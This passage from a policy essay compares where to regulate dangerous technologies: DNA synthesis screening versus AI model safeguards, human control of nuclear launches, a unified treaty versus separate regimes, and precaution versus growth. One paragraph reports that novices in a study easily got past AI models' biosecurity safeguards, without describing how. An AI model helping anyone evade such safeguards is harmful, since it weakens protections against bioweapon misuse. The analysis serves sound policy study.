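The EU does not currently have a general screening requirement, though it requires licences to export the genetic material of certain pathogens. The European Commission included screening in the Biotech Act it proposed in December 2025. Britain has made mandatory screening a priority, and New Zealand has introduced legislation.

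Foreign suppliers may follow American rules without a treaty because they want American customers. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects that some will screen so they can sell in the American market. A German supplier has already adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank.

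### The June 2026 letter

According to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), a large group of scientists, executives and former officials asked Congress on 3 June 2026 to make nucleic acid synthesis screening mandatory. FAI, one of the organisers, published the full text as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

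The letter's signatories asked that suppliers and machine makers check sequences, verify customers, and keep records so that investigators can trace a dangerous order. The letter describes the evidence on present AI risks as "genuinely mixed" and adds that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". This is probably why people who disagree about almost everything else in AI policy could sign it. Sayash Kapoor, who has argued that AI is a fairly normal technology, signed alongside people building what they expect to become superintelligence.

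The letter doesn't ask for any rule on AI models. An AI company has an interest in recommending rules for another industry, so its support is weak evidence that AI models don't need rules. The DNA suppliers who signed are more persuasive because they would have to do the checking. But they also stand to gain, since many already pay for screening and compete with firms that don't.

### Control the physical step, or the model too?

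People who would focus rules on the physical step argue that this protects against attackers wherever they get their knowledge. An attacker might learn from a chatbot, a textbook or a former weapons scientist, but would still need physical material.

IFP makes the most detailed case for applying rules to DNA orders. With outside partners, it compared these orders with more than 200 other points where governments could intervene, including pipettes and safety cabinets. It preferred DNA orders for three reasons. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen uses synthetic DNA. An order for part of the smallpox genome reveals far more about a customer's intentions than an order for pipettes. And only about 200 companies in the world make gene-length DNA, with 25 percent in the United States, 33 percent in China and 11 percent in the EU.

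IFP argues that screening can be useful without being universal. In its own model, though, screening by a small share of suppliers achieved almost nothing, and the benefits rose quickly only after coverage passed 50 or 60 percent. IFP therefore aims for 80 percent, which voluntary screening has not reached in two decades. This makes its comparison with LoJack, a hidden transmitter that let American police find stolen cars, somewhat misleading. Thefts fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2 percent of cars had LoJack, because thieves couldn't tell which cars they were. IFP also warns that a public list of firms that screen would undermine the uncertainty that deters attackers. A rule for federal grantees would reveal those firms, because it has to tell grantees which suppliers they may use. A rule for all suppliers avoids this problem.

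People who want to control the AI model as well reply that physical checks are incomplete. Gronvall objects that scientists can alter organisms in many ways without ordering synthetic genes. Screening tools also have to recognise dangerous sequences, which is harder when software can design new ones. For this reason, NTI wants NIST to test the tools against AI-designed sequences. The research organisation RAND recommends several layers of protection, including limits on access to AI and detection of misuse, because no single safeguard can stop everyone.

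Controls on AI models also have gaps. A company can watch for suspicious questions to a model on its own servers, but not to one that people run on their own computers. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study got past the safeguards easily. Strict refusals also affect students, doctors and vaccine researchers, who ask many of the questions an attacker would. One compromise is to give vetted scientists access to capabilities that are blocked in the public version. Google DeepMind plans something like this with Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which has £100 million of government money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic.

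A calculation with partly invented numbers shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose that 100 people would attempt an attack and that 40 of them couldn't get anywhere without AI. Suppose also that IFP's two targets are met: 80 percent of suppliers screen, and 90 percent of dangerous orders to those suppliers fail. If each attacker makes one order from a random supplier, screening stops

0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent

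of them, which leaves 28 people. Safeguards on models that stop half of those who need AI would leave 80 people by themselves, so screening is much the better choice if a government can have only one. Using both leaves 80 × 0.28, or about 22.

Adding the safeguards stops only about six more people in this case. But if 90 of the 100 needed AI, the safeguards would stop 45 at the first step, and adding them to screening would leave about 15 people instead of 28. If screening stopped only 20 percent of attackers, the safeguards would reduce the number left from 80 to 64, even if only 40 needed AI. The argument for controlling models therefore gets stronger as AI gets better at helping novices, and weaker as screening improves. Screening is now patchy and models are improving quickly, which favours using both screening and safeguards.

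### Human control of nuclear weapons

For AI and nuclear weapons, some governments have focused on who decides to use the weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of those decisions, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in November 2024. None of these governments promised to limit the AI models themselves, and they didn't need to control supplies because they already had the weapons.

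The launch decision is an attractive place for a rule because every deliberate nuclear attack requires one, and keeping a person involved in it places no burden on peaceful users of AI. But other countries can't observe that decision. Neither China nor the United States can inspect the software in the other's command centres.

A human decision also depends on the information the person receives. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An officer with a few minutes to decide might find it harder to overrule an AI system that had always been right before. The commitment to leave the decision to a human would still be met, even if the human had little real influence over it.

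### Choosing the control point

The two cases suggest three questions to ask about each step between a technology and a disaster: how hard it is to avoid, how easily someone can observe it, and how much a rule there would cost legitimate users. Ordering DNA is a good step to regulate by all three measures, though not a perfect one. Making most engineered pathogens requires it, suppliers see both the sequence and the customer, and the checks are cheap. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists several free screening tools, and IFP cites a study in which AI reduced the cost of checking a customer from about $14 to $1.18. A British analysis estimated that mandatory screening would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 it cost. That estimate depends on a guess about how likely an engineered pandemic is, so it is less certain than the evidence that screening is cheap.

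General AI models are a worse place to apply rules. Attackers can manage without them or use one that no company monitors, and refusals inconvenience many harmless users. Biological design tools fall in between. They have far fewer users, so checking those users would cost less, but many of the tools are already public. Laboratories are hard for attackers to avoid, and inspections can reveal a lot, but inspectors are unlikely to reach a hidden laboratory.

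The release of a pathogen scores highest on the first and third questions, because nobody can cause an outbreak without it and banning it does not burden legitimate users. But a rule at that step is very poor protection, since the damage may be irreversible by the time anyone notices. The test therefore needs a fourth question: is there still time to stop the harm after someone observes the step?

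The best place to apply a rule can change. If benchtop machines become cheap enough to replace most orders, suppliers will see much less of what people make, and the check will have to be inside the machine. In preparation, the new American policy requires new machines to refuse unauthorised jobs. This requirement is much easier to introduce now, while there are few machines, than after thousands of laboratories have bought machines without the check.

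## Should powerful technologies share one framework?

Legislators who agree that several technologies need safety rules must still decide how much of the work to combine. At one extreme, a single agency would license, inspect and punish in every field, from reactors to AI models. At the other, separate agencies would share only a forecast or a hotline for worried employees.

### Seven reasons for a single regime

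In December 2012 Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, attended a conference where most of the talks on emerging technologies dealt with either synthetic biology or nanotechnology. He noticed that most of the ideas applied equally well to any emerging technology. The next month Baum published seven reasons for a single regime, which fall into three groups:

- **Shared expertise.** One office could forecast new technologies in every field, and one team could learn to weigh the benefits and harms of dual-use research.
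- **Shared politics.** Supporters would need to get only one law passed, and regulators could use the same methods to build relationships with companies, universities and campaigners.
- **Shared features of laboratories.** In each field the danger comes from research and development, laboratories have commercial reasons for secrecy, and employees who see something dangerous are under pressure to keep quiet.

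Forecasting methods such as asking experts, tracking costs and checking old predictions are useful in any field. Unlike a nuclear regulator, a general office also has a reason to look for technologies that nobody has named yet. It would still need specialists, since someone who is good at predicting chip prices can't judge how close scientists are to making mirror bacteria.

Expertise in dual-use research transfers less well between fields. The questions are similar, but the answers depend on the details of each field. The dispute over airborne bird flu depended largely on whether a similar strain might arise naturally, which a generalist could not have determined.

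The political argument is doubtful. One bill is easier to pass than ten only if it doesn't attract the opponents of all ten. A bill on AI has to get past AI companies, while a joint bill might also have to get past drug companies, chemical manufacturers, universities and the armed forces. The June 2026 letter on DNA screening avoided this problem by asking for one narrow rule. Relationships don't transfer very well either, since knowing the country's virologists is little help in dealing with chip makers. Baum concedes that each technology needs some relationships of its own.

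The historian Michael Bess argues in *Planet in Peril* (2022) that efforts to control fossil fuels, nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and AI all face the same obstacle: each country fears falling behind its rivals if it holds back. If he is right, separate treaties could all fail for the same reason. He proposes strengthening global institutions gradually over the next century and a half. That might help with every technology, but it supports improving international cooperation in general more than writing a single rulebook. His plan also looks much too slow for AI. In 2022, Bess expected the hardest problems of controlling AI to be three to five decades away.

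Whistleblower protection is probably the best rule for these technologies to share. Employees of virus laboratories and AI companies can both lose their jobs for reporting a danger, and both need legal protection and someone independent to talk to. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier AI developers, but not biologists at other private companies. A general law could protect both groups, along with people working on technologies that no statute mentions. The office receiving the reports would need access to specialists, and secret military work would need a separate channel.

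Baum also wants one standard of transparency and one protocol for monitoring laboratories. This is his weakest suggestion, because the inspections have little in common. Nuclear inspectors can take swabs that reveal traces of enriched uranium, and, as Bess points out, nuclear weapons leave a radioactive signature. Software has no such signature, so an AI inspector would have to examine training records, computer security and the model's behaviour. An inspector of a pathogen laboratory would look at freezers and air filters. A merged inspectorate would need a separate department for each field. The fields could still share legal rules, such as a right of entry, protection for trade secrets and penalties for refusing an inspection.

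Looking for danger in research and development works well for a technology like mirror life, which nobody has made yet, but poorly for nuclear arsenals or AI models that people have already downloaded.

### A treaty for emerging technologies

The most detailed plan for an integrated regime came from one of Baum's colleagues, the lawyer Grant Wilson. Wilson, in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, proposed a treaty that would begin with bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. Part of his reason for putting them together was that he expected them to overlap, for example in a weapon that used a nanoparticle to carry an engineered organism. The treaty would work roughly like this:

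1. **A finding of concern.** An international body of experts decides whether the evidence gives "reasonable grounds for concern" that a technology's risk is above the acceptable level. Wilson takes this test from European guidance on the precautionary principle.
2. **Restrictions.** Every member state must then regulate the technology as the treaty requires, or ban it until researchers know more.
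3. **Rebuttal.** Anyone who wants to continue developing or using the technology has to rebut the grounds for concern.
4. **Review.** Special "science courts", either national or international, hear disputes.
5. **Amendment.** If the experts want to change the treaty or add a technology, they draft a resolution. It binds all members if a majority, or perhaps two-thirds, vote for it.

The expert body would resemble the US Environmental Protection Agency, with powers to require permits, set laboratory rules and ban products. Its members would include scientists, lawyers, officials and representatives of the public. Laboratories doing sufficiently dangerous work would have to register and open their records to inspectors. States would also have to limit these laboratories to a number their regulators could oversee.

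Wilson has a separate rule for risks whose probability nobody can estimate. The experts would identify steps to prevent an extremely bad worst case, and states would have to take them if the cost was modest. One of his examples is a failsafe for any superintelligent AI that controls weapons. A stricter option is to forbid scientists to make certain highly lethal viruses until experts have shown that a vaccine would prevent deaths on a global scale.

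The voting rule would be hard for governments to accept. Wilson cites the Montreal Protocol as his model, but its two-thirds vote only tightens limits on chemicals that its members have already agreed to control. Under his treaty, a majority could impose rules on a country for a technology that did not exist when that country joined. States could overrule the experts, but only by another majority or two-thirds vote. In a shorter essay in *Emerging Technologies*, Wilson (2012) acknowledges that countries would want a veto. A veto for each country would make the treaty easier to join, but would let any government shield its own laboratories.

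### The collider lawsuits

Wilson's main evidence that ordinary courts can't handle such risks is the lawsuits over the Large Hadron Collider, a machine that almost all physicists considered safe. The collider, run by the European research organisation CERN near Geneva, smashes particles together in a ring 27 kilometres around. Before it started in 2008, a few critics feared it might create a black hole or the strange matter in Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" example. They went to courts in several countries and to the European Court of Human Rights, and lost every time.

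Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in federal court in Hawaii to stop the collider. The court dismissed the case in 2008 because American involvement in the collider was not a "major federal action" under environmental law. Two years later an appeals court ruled that Wagner had no standing to sue. He had shown at most "potential adverse consequences", but the law required a "credible threat of harm". The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order without giving reasons.

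Wilson objects that a test of this kind looks at how likely the harm is and ignores how large it would be. He cites an estimate by the astronomer Martin Rees that the collider had about a one in 50 million chance of causing a global catastrophe. If that catastrophe killed all 8 billion people alive today, the expected number of deaths would be

8,000,000,000 ÷ 50,000,000 = 160.

A court would normally take very seriously a project expected to kill 160 people. But Rees's figure was not a measurement, and there were good reasons to think the true risk was far lower. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it. Wilson and Bess disagree about how independent the safety reviews were. Wilson complains that CERN's own scientists wrote almost all of them, while Bess describes several teams of independent physicists who convincingly ruled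 out a disaster.

The courts therefore probably reached the right result. But the American court's reasoning could also have defeated a lawsuit against a dangerous experiment, because the case ended before anyone tested the physics at trial. This supports Wilson's claim that there is a gap, though the collider is a poor example of a danger that slipped through it.

Wilson's science courts would have judges with scientific training, who would have to consider minority opinions, including untestable ones. American federal judges usually ask whether expert evidence is testable and whether other scientists accept it. A theory about the end of the world tends to fail on both counts, partly because testing it would risk causing the disaster. But people can invent any number of untestable disasters, and a court that took them all seriously could stop almost any large experiment.

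A better solution may be to examine the safety assessment instead of the physics. In *Safeguarding the Far Future*, a doctoral thesis on the collider dispute, Arvidsson (2023) proposes that reviewers look for reasons to doubt an assessment, such as weak theory, faulty work, neglect or bias. Finding an assessment unreliable would not automatically ban the project. Judges who can't follow the equations can still find out whether the assessors worked for the laboratory they were assessing. They could ask the same question about a virus experiment or an AI company's safety report, so different technologies could share this kind of review. It would still need a court or agency with authority over the organisation, which is difficult with CERN because it is an international body with legal immunities.

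### One machine, step by step

The earlier hypothetical example of a cheap machine that assembles toxic compounds to order shows how Wilson's procedure might work. Suppose his treaty has 120 members and requires a two-thirds vote for amendments.

The first problem is that the treaty initially covers only bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI, and the machine is a product of chemistry. The experts therefore draft a resolution to add it, and 80 countries have to vote in favour. Suppose this takes a year, during which the company sells several thousand machines.

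The experts can then find reasonable grounds for concern, because a university team has shown that the machine can produce a nerve agent from ingredients anyone can buy. After that finding, members have to suspend sales. The company adds a lock that blocks dangerous recipes, but testers hired by the experts break it within a week. The company then redesigns the machine so that a remote server must approve each job. This version passes the tests, and the experts allow sales to customers with a permit. A rival firm, whose machine can make only a few harmless compounds, asks a science court for an exemption and gets one.

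Putting the burden of proof on the company works well here, because it knows the machine best and can produce evidence fairly cheaply. It would work less well for a technology whose safety nobody knows how to demonstrate, because the rule would amount to a ban of unknown length.

The year-long wait before the vote is the procedure's main weakness. Wilson could shorten it by letting the experts impose temporary restrictions on anything that meets the test of concern, but states would be even more reluctant to accept that.

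Rules for the machine would also overlap with an existing treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention already bans using the machine to make a nerve agent as a weapon, and the inspectors who understand nerve agents work for that convention's organisation. That organisation and the new treaty's body could give a factory conflicting instructions. Governments could merge the two, but the chemical convention has 193 members, and any country that stayed out of the new treaty might end up with weaker obligations than it has now.

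### Reasons to keep the regimes separate

Separate regimes make it easier to build each set of rules around the right control point, such as uranium for bombs or DNA orders for pathogens. They also let governments agree on one technology at a time. A country that would never open its military computers to inspectors might accept rules on DNA orders, but might reject a single treaty that covered both.

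Cihon and colleagues studied a narrower question, whether AI alone should have one central international body, but much of their evidence comes from other fields. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26 percent. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut. The later talks also covered harder subjects, so the number of countries explains only part of the delay. An integrated technology treaty would have both problems because it would involve many countries and cover many difficult subjects.

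Wide membership can also weaken the rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change limited its legal obligations so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. Cihon and colleagues suspect that a central body will usually have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Neither choice is good for controlling pathogens, because they can spread from any country.

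Another advantage of separate regimes is that one can fail without ending the others. When New START expired in February 2026, inspections of chemical plants continued. If one treaty had covered both subjects, a quarrel about warheads might have stopped the chemical inspections too.

However, a central institution can be much more powerful than separate ones. The World Trade Organization has so much influence that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Separate regimes can also work against each other, as when the ozone treaty encouraged a switch to HFCs, which made climate change worse. Governments now have to divide their attention among hundreds of environmental agreements, and poor countries can't afford to send experts to every meeting.

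Powerful countries can exploit a scattered system by moving talks to whichever body suits them. Developed countries moved talks on intellectual property from one United Nations body to another and then to the World Trade Organization, over the protests of developing countries. Moving talks can also help, as when campaigners against landmines left a stalled forum and got a ban through a new treaty.

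Both a single regulator and a system of separate forums are vulnerable to lobbying. Companies can concentrate their lobbying on a single regulator, while having a dozen forums favours those that can afford to attend them all.

Cihon and colleagues think a central body could work if it was well designed and covered "a set of coherent issues". DNA suppliers, benchtop DNA machines and biological design tools would make a fairly coherent set, but chatbots and reactors would not. Cihon and colleagues also suggest monitoring whether existing bodies contradict one another, cooperate, and fill gaps on their own. The present system does badly at filling gaps, since almost no rules cover biological design tools.

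### What happened when America merged 22 agencies

The United States tried a large merger after the attacks of September 2001. In 2003 it combined all or part of 22 agencies, with about 180,000 employees, into the Department of Homeland Security. The department was responsible for borders, airports and the Secret Service, among other things. It also absorbed the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which had been independent.

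The merger helped at the border, where one officer could do work that had previously involved separate customs, immigration and agricultural inspectors. But it didn't simplify the politics in the way Baum's argument would suggest. The commission that investigated the 2001 attacks reported in 2004 that the department's leaders had to appear before 88 congressional committees and subcommittees.

Emergency management went badly. The Department of Homeland Security moved some of FEMA's preparedness work to other offices. In 2005 Hurricane Katrina killed well over 1,000 people, and the federal response was notoriously slow. Congress returned most of the preparedness work to FEMA in a 2006 law, which also required a national preparedness system, according to Congress's auditor, GAO. In February 2025 GAO added the delivery of federal disaster aid to its list of high-risk programmes.

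Some members of Congress want to undo this part of the merger. In September 2025 a House committee voted 57 to 3 for a bill to reform FEMA (NEMA, *Legislative Update*, 2025). The bill would make FEMA a cabinet-level agency again. The full House had not yet voted on it as of February 2026 (NEMA, *Legislative Update*, 2026). President Trump has gone further and called for dissolving FEMA in its current form (Congressional Research Service, *The FEMA Act of 2025*, 2026).

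Katrina shows how a merged department can neglect one part of its mission when another dominates its politics, as terrorism did after 2001. In a merged technology agency, AI might dominate in the same way, and the staff who inspect pathogen laboratories could be neglected until the next outbreak. Katrina does not prove that the merger was a mistake, however. Flood walls failed, state and local officials made serious errors, and FEMA had inexperienced leaders, and any of these could have happened without a merger.

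### A framework treaty with protocols

Governments could combine some functions across technologies and keep others separate. In a framework treaty, members accept a few general duties, such as assessing risks, warning other countries and protecting whistleblowers. Each technology then gets its own protocol, with its own thresholds and inspectors. A country can join the framework and only some of the protocols.

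The Convention on Biological Diversity shows how little a framework achieves if its protocols are weak. The 1992 convention directs members to "regulate, manage or control" the risks of modified organisms but doesn't specify how. The Cartagena Protocol, adopted in 2000, is more detailed, but Wilson explains that it concentrates on organisms that cross borders and leaves each country to decide which risks are acceptable. If a modified virus escapes from a laboratory and might reach another country, the protocol requires that country to be warned, but it doesn't set safety standards for the laboratory. A 2010 supplement on liability deals mostly with what happens after damage occurs.

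Protocols can also be slow. A government first proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1986, and the protocol took effect 12 years later, according to the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017). It took this long even though it dealt with one kind of weapon and had an existing framework treaty to build on.

Wilson and Baum (2013), in *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, looked for an organisation that could host a treaty on emerging technologies. The UN General Assembly has the authority, but only governments and certain UN bodies can put items on its agenda. AI and geoengineering fall outside the World Health Organization's mandate, while engineered viruses and AI seem to fall outside the UN Environment Programme's. Wilson and Baum preferred a new body that would begin by studying the technologies and later draft a treaty. They also warned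 of "treaty fatigue", since some poor countries lack the staff to administer more agreements and some rich ones don't want to pay for them.

No such treaty exists as of late 2026, but governments have used the modular approach within single fields. In May 2025, members of the World Health Organization adopted a Pandemic Agreement but left its most disputed subject, how to share pathogen samples and the benefits from them, to a later annex. This let them settle the rest of the text first.

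### A coordinator without regulatory power

A coordinating body would leave existing regulators in charge and try to close gaps in what they cover. The Global Priorities Project suggested a UN office for existential risk that would support research, connect scientists with the relevant agencies and warn of new dangers. It could begin as a small team inside an existing UN body, such as the one for disaster risk.

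The office would be far easier to create than a regulator because states would give up no authority. The Global Priorities Project also warned that if the office is weak, other agencies may decide that catastrophic risks are no longer their responsibility, and the world could pay less attention to them than before. The office would also need steady funding and a government willing to champion it.

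By late 2026 the UN had not set up an office of this kind, but other UN bodies had begun to do some of its work. The UN disaster-risk office (UNDRR) examined global and existential hazards together in *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023). The Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, which wrote the brief on mirror life, can study any technology. Neither body can make a government or an agency respond.

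### One assessment of six hazards

The United States has tried sharing only the assessment of risks. Its Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to coordinate a study with officials from more than a dozen departments and agencies. The act, in *Title 6* of the U.S. Code, calls for estimates of catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, a list of threats, including very unlikely ones, and recommendations for new laws. It defines existential risk only as the risk of human extinction, so a permanent dictatorship would not count.

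RAND carried out the first assessment. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, compared six hazards:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | How to make it less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Very little | Build safer systems or pause development |
| Asteroids and comets | Global devastation about every 10 million years | Geological record and astronomy | Deflect the object |
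| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects | Reduce arsenals and tensions |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good on near-term temperatures | Cut emissions |
| Pandemics | No single figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for engineered ones | Safer laboratories, vaccines |
| Supervolcanoes | About every 15,000 years | Poor on timing and global effects | No credible method |

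Comparing the hazards side by side helps officials see that the evidence on AI and engineered pathogens is much thinner than the evidence on asteroids, which is a good reason to spend more on studying AI and pathogens. Willis and colleagues also found that several hazards share causes, such as fast technological change and weak international cooperation, and that the hazards can make one another worse. Agencies that each handle a single hazard could easily miss these connections.

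The last column supports keeping the rules separate, because knowing how to deflect an asteroid does not help an agency secure a virus laboratory. A single office can still compare the two dangers without managing either.

A common scale is harder to achieve than the Act suggests. Congress asked for estimates of likelihood, but a range from negligible to over 80 percent is little help in setting a budget. Willis and colleagues described the quality of the evidence rather than focusing on probabilities. For AI and nuclear war this was probably wise, because a precise figure would have made guesses look like measurements.

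The assessment has no legal force, and its findings do not necessarily represent the department's official views. The Act set a deadline of December 2023, but the department published the report around the end of October 2024, going by the date of Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* (2024). FEMA has trouble even with more familiar dangers. GAO's *Disaster Risk* (2026) found that the agency had only partly followed leading practices in producing its National Risk Index, which covers natural hazards in the United States.

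The Act requires a new report every ten years, so the next one is due in December 2033. That interval is short enough for volcanoes but far too long for AI, especially if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that a century of technological progress could soon fit into less than a decade. Congress could ask for yearly updates on AI and engineered pathogens and keep the ten-year schedule for the other hazards.

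## When would broader rules do more harm than good?

A safety rule can leave people worse off than no rule if it targets the wrong danger, delays a useful invention, gives officials powers they later abuse, or pushes risky work into countries without inspectors. These problems tend to grow as rules reach more technologies, because lawmakers have to regulate fields they understand less well.

### Lawmakers know too little

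In the 2026 law-review article *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson argues that new technologies rarely need new laws. He describes a cycle in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. The Catholic Church, for example, praised printing as a "divine art" but later feared that books would undermine its authority.

Much of Dickinson's case rests on the "knowledge problem", an idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Millions of people each hold a small part of the information needed for a good decision, and much of it is practical know-how that nobody has written down. To write good rules for self-driving cars, legislators would have to understand sensors and software, how much risk people in each town accept, and what the local roads and weather are like. Dickinson points out that after decades of research, scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is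 harmful. He doubts that lawmakers know enough to write wise rules on generative AI.

His example of a law that aged badly is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to punish hackers. A 1996 amendment extended it to practically any computer connected to the internet. Under its wording, an employee who broke company policy by looking at social media on an office computer might have committed a federal offence. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021, and three of the nine justices dissented.

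Dickinson would rather have courts apply the old general rules on fraud, negligence and property to new facts. He doesn't oppose all new legislation, but he wants it to be rare, modest and general.

Waiting to regulate also has a problem, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980 and which is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can control it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and control is slow and expensive. For example, chemists introduced CFCs around 1930 as safe refrigerants that neither burn nor poison people. A ban would have cost almost nothing then, but nobody had a reason to propose one. By 1974, when two chemists worked out that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, the chemicals were in refrigerators and spray cans all over the world.

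The CFC problem turned out fairly well because the damage was gradual and the ozone layer can recover. Waiting for conclusive evidence fails when the first accident is irreversible, because the evidence is the disaster itself. Dickinson's main examples, such as deepfakes and deceptive websites, leave victims who can sue, but a catastrophe might leave no one able to.

Lawmakers can also foresee some dangers better than others. Sandberg's chapter on steering invention, *Differential Technology Development*, suggests that a danger is easier to foresee when it follows from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than ordinary ones long before anyone built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. But in the 1960s, Soviet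 censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated it and used it to design stealth bombers.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković suggests mapping which technologies depend on which others, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that people can find the most dangerous ones before anyone invents them. He compares this to the knowledge of a good car mechanic, who can't describe every part but knows what each group of parts does. Nobody has a map nearly that good for technology as a whole, and a detailed one might also help someone build the dangerous technologies it shows.

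Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct later. A duty to notify a regulator fits that advice, as does a ban that ends after five years unless legislators renew it. Notification also gives officials some of the information they lack. Dickinson's objection is much stronger against detailed, permanent rules about how engineers must build something.

### Weak and strong precaution

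The usual response to uncertainty about risks is the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong forms. Under the weak form, uncertainty about a serious hazard is no reason to delay protection. The 1992 Rio Declaration includes a version that applies to serious or irreversible environmental damage and supports only cost-effective measures. A government that follows the weak form can still weigh costs and decide to do nothing.

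Under stronger forms of the precautionary principle, uncertainty is a reason to require protection. A common version requires whoever wants to use a technology to show that it is safe first. Wilson's proposed treaty would impose a similar requirement, but only after experts have found reasonable grounds for concern.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has few objections to the weak form, but he argues that the strong form can forbid both acting and not acting. If a country is considering a new vaccine that might have a rare side effect the trials missed, the strong principle forbids allowing it. But banning the vaccine might let a disease kill thousands of people, so the principle forbids the ban too. In practice, people avoid this contradiction by noticing only one of the two risks, often the newer or more frightening one. Dickinson quotes Sunstein's warning that elected officials have strong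 incentives to respond to excessive fear.

Sunstein still defended a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes, under which governments take special care to avoid the worst outcomes when nobody can estimate their probability, while also weighing the precautions' costs and the new risks they create. The principle is easy to apply to mirror life, because a ban would do little harm. It is much harder to apply to advanced AI, which might cause a catastrophe or help to prevent one.

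### What people lose

Germany's nuclear phase-out is a well-documented case of precaution that did serious harm. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government shut down eight of the country's 17 reactors, and the last three closed in April 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power. They put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of this came from deaths due to air pollution, which they estimated at about 1,100 a year in an earlier version of their study.

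At that rate, the phase-out would kill more people in four years than the roughly 4,000 that a United Nations forum expected Chernobyl's radiation to kill among the most exposed groups. (Other estimates for Chernobyl are much higher.) The pollution deaths get far less attention because nobody can identify which patients died from the added pollution.

Rules can also deprive the public of useful competition. Dickinson describes a Mississippi law that makes social media platforms verify their users' ages. The small network Bluesky withdrew from the state, and Mastodon said it didn't have the means to comply, while the largest companies could afford to.

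Germany shut down a useful technology, which most safety rules don't do. The expense of inspecting a reactor is far smaller than the harm from a coal plant's smoke. Legislators should ask what people will use instead. If the substitute is nearly as good and much safer, as with most of the chemicals that replaced CFCs, even a ban may do little harm. If the substitute is coal, a ban can easily cause more deaths than it prevents.

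### Can faster growth make the world safer?

Slowing technology down could even make an existential catastrophe more likely. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) starts from the premise that once a risky technology exists, halting progress does not remove the danger. A world that stopped inventing things today would keep its nuclear weapons and face the risk of using them every year from then on.

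Growth can reduce this danger by bringing technical solutions sooner and by making people richer, since richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety. An extra car matters less to someone who already has two, and they have a longer and better future to lose. The yearly risk may therefore rise at first and later fall. Economists call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that some of them see in pollution. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) summarises Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model, faster growth makes individual years more dangerous for a while but reduces the number of dangerous years.

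*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) writes the yearly risk in the newer model as

m = m̃ × C^ε × x^β,

where C is consumption, 1 − x is the share of output that society gives up for safety, and m̃, ε and β are constants. If ε is 1 and β is 2, doubling consumption doubles the risk, but reducing x from 1 to 0.7 roughly halves it again (0.7² = 0.49). So a society that gave up 30 percent of its output for safety could cancel the extra risk. That would be a huge sacrifice for a poor country and a more bearable one for a very rich one.

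The experiments that produce new technology may be dangerous too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this danger transition risk, which resembles Bostrom's step risk. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they write that growth leaves the total risk from experiments unchanged if it only makes the same experiments happen sooner. But faster growth raises transition risk if the danger grows more than proportionally with the pace of experiments.

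A made-up example shows how these effects combine. Suppose that humanity has to take 100 steps of invention to reach safety, and that existing dangers carry a 0.1 percent risk each year. Suppose also that a step carries a 0.05 percent risk at a pace of one step a year, and that this risk rises in proportion to the pace. If g is the number of steps a year, then

total risk ≈ 100 × (0.1% ÷ g + 0.05% × g).

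| Steps a year | Years needed | Risk from existing dangers | Transition risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 20% | 2.5% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| 4 | 25 | 2.5% | 20% | 22.5% |

The safest pace is about 1.4 steps a year, with a total risk of about 14 percent. This total slightly overstates the chance of disaster because it simply adds the risks together. Stagnating or moving much faster would be more dangerous. If each step carried the same risk at any pace, faster would always be safer.

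If good safety rules on existing weapons halved the yearly risk to 0.05 percent, the safest pace would fall to one step a year and the total risk would fall to 10 percent.

The model's optimistic result depends on several assumptions:

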